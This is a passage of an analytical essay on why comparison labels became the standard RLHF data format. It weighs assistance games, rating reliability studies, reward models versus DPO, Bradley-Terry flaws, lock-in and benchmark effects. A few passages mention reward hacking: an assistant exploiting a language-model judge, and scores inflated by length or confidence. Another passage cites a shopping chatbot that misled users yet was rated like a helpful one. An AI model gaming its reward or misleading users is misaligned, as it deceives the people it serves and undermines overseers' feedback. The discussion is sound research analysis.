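An assistance game treats the person and the assistant as two players working towards the same goal, which only the person knows. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does, including what they correct and what they leave alone. Alan Fern and colleagues described the idea in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors described it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Fern had also worked on one of the 2012 comparison experiments that RLHF's developers later followed, so the two lines of research overlapped early on.

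Both players try to maximise the same quantity:

average of Σ *γ*^(*t*−1) × *R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; *θ*)

The sum runs over the steps *t* of the task. *R* is the reward for the person's action *a*_H and the assistant's action *a*_R in situation *s*, and *γ* makes later rewards count slightly less. The goal is *θ*, which the assistant never sees. Because the reward depends on the goal and not on the person's approval, the assistant gains nothing by fooling them. It can also benefit from asking questions, such as whether the person has a fever, before giving advice about a headache that might be dangerous.

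To infer the goal, the assistant needs a model of how people behave. Suppose it is helping someone build a wall, the person is equally likely to want a tall wall or a short one, and they remove the top block. If people who want a short wall do this 20% of the time, and people who want a tall one do it by mistake 1% of the time, the chance that the person wants a short wall is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%. If people make that mistake 10% of the time, the chance is only 67%, so an assistant that assumes 1% will be far too confident.

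For years researchers solved only tiny assistance games, typically with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that it cannot see. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, whether the person or the assistant places it. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, too many to consider one by one.

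PPO, the algorithm that many RLHF projects use, taught the assistant to do almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't yet know the plan usually places the wrong block. AssistanceZero separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each of the 1,100 positions and predicts the person's next action. The system uses these predictions to simulate possible moves before choosing one, much as a chess program does. In tests with a simulated person, it built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best PPO assistant, and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

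### Data, computing and the missing human model

The human data for AssistanceZero was very cheap. Five people recorded 18 building sessions, and another 16 received $20 each, $320 in total, to test the finished assistants. Computing was a larger obstacle, because the assistant has to practise through long games and plan before each move. To make this practical, the team wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft.

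No one could sit through all that practice, so a simulated person had to take part. In RLHF, the reward model only has to predict which answer people prefer. In an assistance game, the simulated person has to act like a real one throughout the task. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several ways to build one:

| Simulated person | Error in predicting real people's actions | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
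|---|---|---|
| Trained with PPO to build well | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained with AlphaZero, a planning algorithm, to build well | 6.85 | 100% |
| Trained to imitate the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Simulated people that built as well as they could were too efficient to resemble real ones. Those that only imitated the recordings fell behind as their small mistakes added up. Simulations that combined imitation with planning resembled real people most closely overall, and the team used them to train the assistant for its human study.

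The 16 participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. But the imitation assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help, and more demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. The team didn't test RLHF, partly because people would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The study therefore shows that assistance games can work on a fairly large problem, but it doesn't show whether they work better than RLHF, the standard method.

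Assistance games are harder to apply to conversation than to Minecraft, because conversation has no fixed set of moves or exact score. The expense of labels clearly did not keep them out of chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a hidden task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. Good language models make this far more practical than it was in 2016. But an assistant trained this way would learn to help simulated users, who may explain themselves more clearly than real ones. Its reward would also depend on a language model's judgment, which it could learn to exploit.

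## Theoretical merit and other explanations

The price of labels explains only part of why comparison labels became standard. Their defenders argue that people compare answers more consistently than they rate them, and that judging an answer is easier than writing one. There is also evidence that using the labels to train a reward model works better than training a language model directly on the same labels. But a field can also settle on a method for reasons that have little to do with price or merit, such as an early lead or the choice of standard tests.

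### Whether people compare more consistently than they rate

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores in 2017 mainly because people gave them more consistently, and Ziegler and colleagues dropped ratings in 2019 for a similar reason. Studies that tested both formats on the same material have had different results.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had university students judge machine translations from German into English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

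| Measure | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting for how each student used the scale | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| The same, keeping only the most self-consistent students | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Students' agreement with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Translation score after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The adjustment subtracts each student's average score and divides by the spread of their scores, so a student who never gives a five no longer looks harsher than the rest. It addresses one of the problems that led Ziegler and colleagues to drop ratings, but not the problem of annotators who game the quality checks. The difference in self-agreement was not statistically significant. Reward models trained on ratings also predicted translation quality better, but they had the advantage of more data, because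 800 translations yield twice as many ratings per student as comparisons.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that comparisons did better than ratings for judgements of how attractive things look. Annotators' rankings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them. Some annotators gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and others as much as 81%.

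The format can also change the verdict. For *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, first one at a time and then two side by side. The two sets of scores implied different verdicts in 58% of 500 pairs. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, two unrelated sets of verdicts would differ in 67% of pairs, so the agreement was not much better than chance. The researchers suggest that annotators pay attention to different qualities when comparing two answers. If so, the formats may measure different things, and asking which is more consistent misses part of the problem.

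*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticises early RLHF papers for promoting comparisons without evaluating how reliable they were. This is a little unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who did measure how often their annotators agreed. But testing both formats on the same summaries would have answered the criticism better.

Consistency probably depends more on the task and the raters than on the format. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to improve an online shop's translations with 148,000 star ratings from its users, which failed, apparently because the ratings were too unreliable. A method that used the shop's search behaviour worked. The students' ratings of 800 translations, by contrast, were enough to improve a model. None of these studies shows a large enough advantage for comparisons to explain why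 almost everyone uses them.

### How judges can train a model past its teachers

The Llama 2 paper argues that people can recognise an answer better than any they could have written, so training a model on their judgements can improve it more than training it to imitate their answers. The size of this advantage depends on the judge.

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and training teaches the model to write like the best of every 16 attempts, as scored by a judge. With a perfect judge, average quality rises by 1.77 standard deviations. If the judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with real quality, the gain halves to 0.88, which is still large, and the developer can repeat the process with the improved model. The judge's scores rise by 1.77 standard deviations in both cases, but in the second, half of that rise comes from traits that raise the score without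 improving the answer, such as length or confidence.

InstructGPT's results against models trained only to imitate demonstrations are consistent with this argument, although the full model had also learned from more data. The argument favours judgements over demonstrations on merit, and would do so even if demonstrations were free. But it gives no reason to choose comparisons over other forms of judgement, such as scores, thumbs-up ratings or critiques.

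### Why a reward model gets more from the same labels

DPO and RLHF can learn from the same comparisons, but RLHF usually does somewhat better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is puzzling. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the answers a chatbot writes during training add no new human judgements. The paper proves that under ideal conditions both methods should produce the same chatbot.

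They then compared two ways of training small models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO's loss for both so that the optimiser could not account for any difference. They trained the first version directly on human comparisons. For the second, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, had the chatbot write 25 summaries of each post, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new training pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether the team used all the comparisons or only a fraction of them.

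Several explanations did not hold up. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped, which counts against the idea that the extra pairs simply made training easier. An extra round of training with a reward model still helped when all the summaries in the data came from one model, so the benefit does not seem to come from reward models making better use of varied data.

The explanation that survived is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among chatbots that do well by this simple standard, rather than among all possible chatbots. A much smaller reward model worked almost as well as one the size of the chatbot, which suggests that judging was simpler.

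If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging, and the advantage shrank to about one point. Second, they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a specific reference summary. A judge has to know the reference summary to score this way, and anyone who knows it could write it down. The reward model gave no advantage in this test.

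These are good experiments, though they cover one kind of task and small models. They support the case for reward models on merit, since both methods used data that cost the same. But the advantage of reward models is that they need less data. In the researchers' theory, direct training would do as well with unlimited comparisons. Reward models are better partly because human judgements are scarce, so their advantage is not entirely separate from the cost of data. The theory also applies to reward models trained on other labels, so it does not explain the choice of comparisons.

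### One theory for every kind of feedback

Smitha Milli, who later led the audit of Twitter's ranking, helped develop a theory that covers many kinds of feedback at once. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice that tells a robot something about the reward the person has in mind. The probability that a person chooses option *c* is

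P(*c*) = exp(*β* × *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *r*(*c*′))

Here *r*(*c*) is the reward of the behaviour that option *c* stands for, *β* measures how reliably the person picks better options, and the sum runs over every option *c*′ they could have chosen. With two options and *β* = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Kinds of feedback differ in the options the person chooses from. In a comparison, the person picks one of two options, while in a demonstration they choose from everything they could have done. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on, so the robot can infer that its plan was bad. Because each kind of feedback is a choice, the robot can combine them all into a single estimate of the reward. This requires an assumption about which options the person considered, and a wrong assumption leads to a wrong estimate.

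The robot can also use the theory to choose which kind of feedback to request next. It estimates how much each kind would reduce its uncertainty about the reward, and requests the most informative one. Jeon and colleagues tried this in simulated grid worlds, where a route's reward depended on the colours of the squares it crossed. Demonstrations were most informative at first because a single one ruled out most possible rewards. Comparisons became more informative later, when only similar rewards remained. InstructGPT also used demonstrations first and comparisons second. However, the simulated people, unlike real demonstrators, never made mistakes.

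This ranking ignores cost. The researchers note that kinds of feedback take different amounts of people's time and that it would be easy to put this into the formula, but they leave that to whoever uses it. The omission can change the answer. Take the earlier estimates for a 300-word chatbot answer, $10 for a demonstration and $1.70 for a comparison, and suppose the information they provide falls as training goes on:

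| Stage | Demonstration | Comparison | More information per label | More information per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 bits | 1 bit | Demonstration | Demonstration (1.0 against 0.59 bits) |
| Late | 2 bits | 0.8 bits | Demonstration | Comparison (0.2 against 0.47 bits) |

The bit counts in this example are invented, but they show that a developer needs prices as well as a theory of information to decide what to buy. Here, comparisons are the right choice late in training only because of price.

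### How much better, and for whom

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method that learns only from wins and losses can always find the model a developer would most want, because wins and losses don't show how much better each winner was.

Suppose model A corrects a dangerous error in an answer about a headache, and model B makes small improvements to the style of two other answers. If the correction is worth 100 and each improvement 0.2, A is far better overall, though B wins two comparisons out of three. If the correction were worth only 0.1, B would be better, but the wins and losses would be the same. An algorithm that uses only those results therefore cannot determine which model is better. Such trade-offs occur in practice. In one DPO run, Whitfill and Slocum measured the loss on 100 held-out comparisons and found that training had lowered the average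 but raised the loss on 27% of them.

The Bradley-Terry formula used in RLHF can recover some of this information from how often people agree. But it gives similar scores to fixing an obvious spelling mistake and to replacing dangerous medical advice with safe advice, because almost everyone will prefer the better answer in both cases. Most datasets also have only one label for each pair, so the developer has to estimate agreement from similar pairs.

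Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and trained a model so that the gap between two answers' scores matched the amount. They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. Annotators said that naming an amount made each label take about 6% to 10% longer. The new model predicted amounts it had not seen with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which answer annotators preferred. Only the new model had trained on amounts, so this was expected, but the researchers also report better results on general tests such as Arena-Hard.

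Nobody actually paid, and an annotator may not know what a medical correction is worth. Still, if a comparison costs a dollar, recording the strength of a preference this way would add at most ten cents, which is strong evidence that price is not what stops developers from using this method. Some developers had already paid for preference strengths on an eight-point scale and then discarded them.

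Combining different people's choices causes another problem. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, scores that match the first two majorities imply that A beats C 80% of the time, but only a third of users prefer A to C. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which hides every group's preference.

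In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) list several proposed repairs. Some loosen the formula's assumptions, some optimize win rate directly, and some add other evidence, such as how long people took to choose. Swamy and colleagues suggest models that take two answers together and predict the winner without scoring either one. All of these repairs still use comparison labels, so this objection counts more against the Bradley-Terry model than against the data.

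*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that the formula is also fragile when people nearly always agree. The formula gives the odds that A beats B as the odds that A beats C divided by the odds that B beats C. Suppose B beats C 98% of the time. If a model learns that A beats C 98.01% of the time, it will predict that A beats B 50% of the time. If it learns 99.99% instead, the formula gives 99.5% (the paper says 96%). A difference of two percentage points in one prediction therefore moves the other from even odds to near certainty. Ranking two chess masters by their results against a beginner has the same problem. Comparing A and B directly would avoid it, but developers cannot do this for every pair of answers that a model might write.

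### Whether preferences are the right target

Fitting a single score to people's choices has a theoretical basis. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if someone's preferences obey a few rules, such as never forming a cycle, a single number for each outcome can represent them. Lambert thinks essentially none of these rules hold in RLHF. People's preferences change while they label and depend on the framing of the question, and they involve several qualities that may not fit on one scale.

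*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong target. On this view, people form preferences from reasons and values when they have to decide, and some of those values may not be measurable on a common scale. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects agree on. For example, someone with a headache may prefer to hear that it is nothing serious, but a good adviser would still mention the warning signs.

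The objection is a convincing criticism of training a chatbot to give people whatever they like, but a less convincing one of comparison labels. An annotator can just as easily say which of two answers better meets a written standard, and Constitutional AI has a language model do this with a list of principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that developers tend to mix judgements about a particular standard with overall preferences, a problem that better instructions to annotators could partly fix.

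They describe their paper as a broad review and research agenda, so it offers no tested method that developers could have adopted. Collective Constitutional AI came close to offering one, and its participants' time cost only about $5,000. The price of data therefore poorly explains why developers still train mainly on preferences.

### What RLHF's originators had in mind

Looking back in 2023 on his RLHF work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, Paul Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He thought about starting with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that feedback from real people would make a stronger case. The first project therefore partly tested whether human data could be affordable. This is good evidence that cost held the approach back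 until someone showed how few labels it needed.

Christiano saw RLHF as a basic step towards methods such as debate, not as the best possible method. These methods also learn from expensive judgements and use much of the same machinery. He had hoped they would start to work with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but later thought he had been wrong by a factor of about 100. Christiano, who is one of debate's inventors, therefore attributes its delay to the weakness of the models rather than the price of the judges.

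He also thought RLHF's commercial advantage was modest because imitation worked nearly as well. He believed ChatGPT would have been about as successful if OpenAI had trained it to imitate well-written conversations. He attributed more of its success to its free, convenient chat window and to most people not having noticed how good language models had become. A critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots.

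Neither Christiano nor his critic could directly test how much RLHF had added to ChatGPT's commercial success, because OpenAI did not release a second version trained only by imitation. Both also had a stake in the answer, because Christiano was defending his research against the charge that it had sped up the development of dangerous AI, and a large commercial effect would strengthen that charge. If Christiano is right, RLHF's advantage over imitation was too small to explain why the whole industry adopted it, and ChatGPT's fame may explain much of that adoption. But he also believed that other researchers would soon have developed RLHF anyway, so he didn't regard its success as an accident.

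### How an early lead can last

Economists have studied how an early lead can turn a product into a standard. The best-known example comes from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept QWERTY dominant even though the later Dvorak layout was faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak. The strong data-cost claim has the same weakness, because it also requires proof that the method that lost out was better.

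W. Brian Arthur set out the mathematics of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A simple example in the same spirit shows how it could apply to training data. Suppose comparison labels are worth 10 to the first research group that uses them, and each group that adopts them makes them worth 1 more to the next, because users share data and code. A rival kind of label is worth only 7 to its first user, perhaps because it costs more, but each adoption makes it worth 2 more to the next.

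The first group chooses comparisons because they are worth 10 to it and the rival is worth 7. For the second group the values are 11 and 7, so it also chooses comparisons, as does every later group. Comparisons are worth 20 to the eleventh group, but the rival would have been worth 27 if the first ten groups had chosen it. Every group makes the best choice available to it, yet from the fifth onwards each is worse off than if everyone had chosen the rival.

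A small subsidy at the start would have changed the outcome. The first group needed a subsidy of just over 3 to switch and the second just over 1, about 4 in total, after which the rival would have won without help. Once ten groups use comparisons, the next group needs 13 to switch, the one after that 11, and so on down to 1, for a total of 49. A temporary price difference can therefore have effects long after prices change.

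Lock-in also makes price changes harder to interpret. If developers keep using comparisons after other labels become cheap, the reason may be that comparisons are better or that the field is locked in. Either would explain why developers converted UltraFeedback's scores and critiques into pairs.

However, lock-in cannot be very strong in this field. Developers moved much of their training to automatic checks soon after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, even though comparisons had years of shared datasets and code behind them. Strong lock-in would have slowed that move, though the checks did not replace comparisons where answers are hard to verify.

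### Hardware, benchmarks and customers

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) argues that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better. Her main example is neural networks, whose basic ideas were decades old by 2012 but became practical only when researchers began to run them on graphics chips designed for video games. By her account, one team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

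RLHF was well placed in this lottery because chatbots and reward models are both usually language models, so anyone who could train one could also train the other. Assistance games were less well placed, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to write their own fast simulator before they could train their assistant.

Computing requirements also influenced which method developers used to train on their comparisons. RLHF with PPO typically keeps four models in memory: the chatbot, a frozen copy, the reward model and a model that predicts future reward. DPO needs only the first two. If each model has 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, PPO needs 64 gigabytes and DPO needs 32, before counting the extra memory that training requires. This difference helps explain why university groups preferred DPO, but it cannot explain the choice of data, because both methods use comparisons.

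Software support only partly explains why paired answers became the standard data format. DPO's popularity gave developers a good reason to store data as chosen and rejected answers, since ready-made code required that format. But TRL, a widely used free library from Hugging Face, has also supported KTO, which uses single-answer labels, since 2024, and there has still been much less work with those labels.

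Benchmarks may have mattered more. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue that shared benchmarks let AI researchers and their funders measure progress without settling disputes about theory. This sped up research but drew the field towards the few methods that scored well. Comparison labels have an advantage under this system because many chatbot tests also use comparisons. On the Arena leaderboard, for instance, users pick the better of two answers. Such tests have become a business, and Lambert reports that Arena's revenue reached a rate of about $100 million a year in 2026.

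A method that improves something these tests don't measure may score no better on them. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people gave almost the same immediate ratings to the chatbot that misled them as to the one that helped them, so a leaderboard based on those ratings would have ranked the two about equally.

Customer demand probably explains what annotators look for better than it does the format of their labels. OpenAI had to please people who wanted help with writing, while Meta wanted people to keep chatting with its characters. Yet both trained on comparisons, and Meta did so after rejecting users' free reactions as its main reward. Demand may also explain why developers have shown little interest in publicly written rules, which few customers ask for.

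### Evidence that would separate the explanations

These explanations make different predictions, and researchers could test most of them:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap data | Developers switch soon after a price falls, even without better results | Dates of price falls, published results and adoption |
| Merit | Comparisons win when every method gets the same budget | A trial with equal budgets |
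| Lock-in | Groups that do not share the field's data and code choose other labels | New fields and isolated companies |
| Hardware and software | Choices change when new tools appear, even if data prices do not | Projects just before and after a release |
| Benchmarks | The ranking of methods changes when the test changes | Old models retested on later outcomes |
| Customers | Companies with different customers choose different labels | Companies of similar size in different markets |

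A trial with equal budgets would be the most useful of these, and it need not be very expensive. By the earlier estimate, the labels for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries cost about $65,000. A developer could spend that much on each of four kinds of data, or about $260,000 in total: demonstrations, comparisons, comparisons with amounts of money, and written critiques. Detecting a 55% win rate between two of the models would take about 800 judgements, so testing all six pairs would take about 4,800. The judges should be experts with time to check the facts, because quick comparisons would favour models trained on quick comparisons.

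The hardest part of comparing the methods would be tuning them fairly. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for RLHF and DPO, and DPO caught on only after developers found that it needed smaller training steps. A less familiar method might do worse just because nobody had done that work for it. Each method would need its own tuning budget, and the researchers would have to report how quickly its results were still improving when that budget ran out.

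New fields offer an easier way to test these explanations. Lambert notes that image generators commonly show several pictures and let the user pick one, so the developer learns which of several options the user prefers, instead of which of two. The format seems to suit the product, since people can take in four pictures at a glance but not four long answers. This fits an explanation based on users' effort better than one based on lock-in, though a single example is weak evidence.

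Developers already hold some of the best evidence. Some Chinese buyers reportedly train models with and without each dataset they purchase, to see whether it was worth the money. If they published those results along with the prices, outsiders could check how often developers turned down more effective data because of its price.
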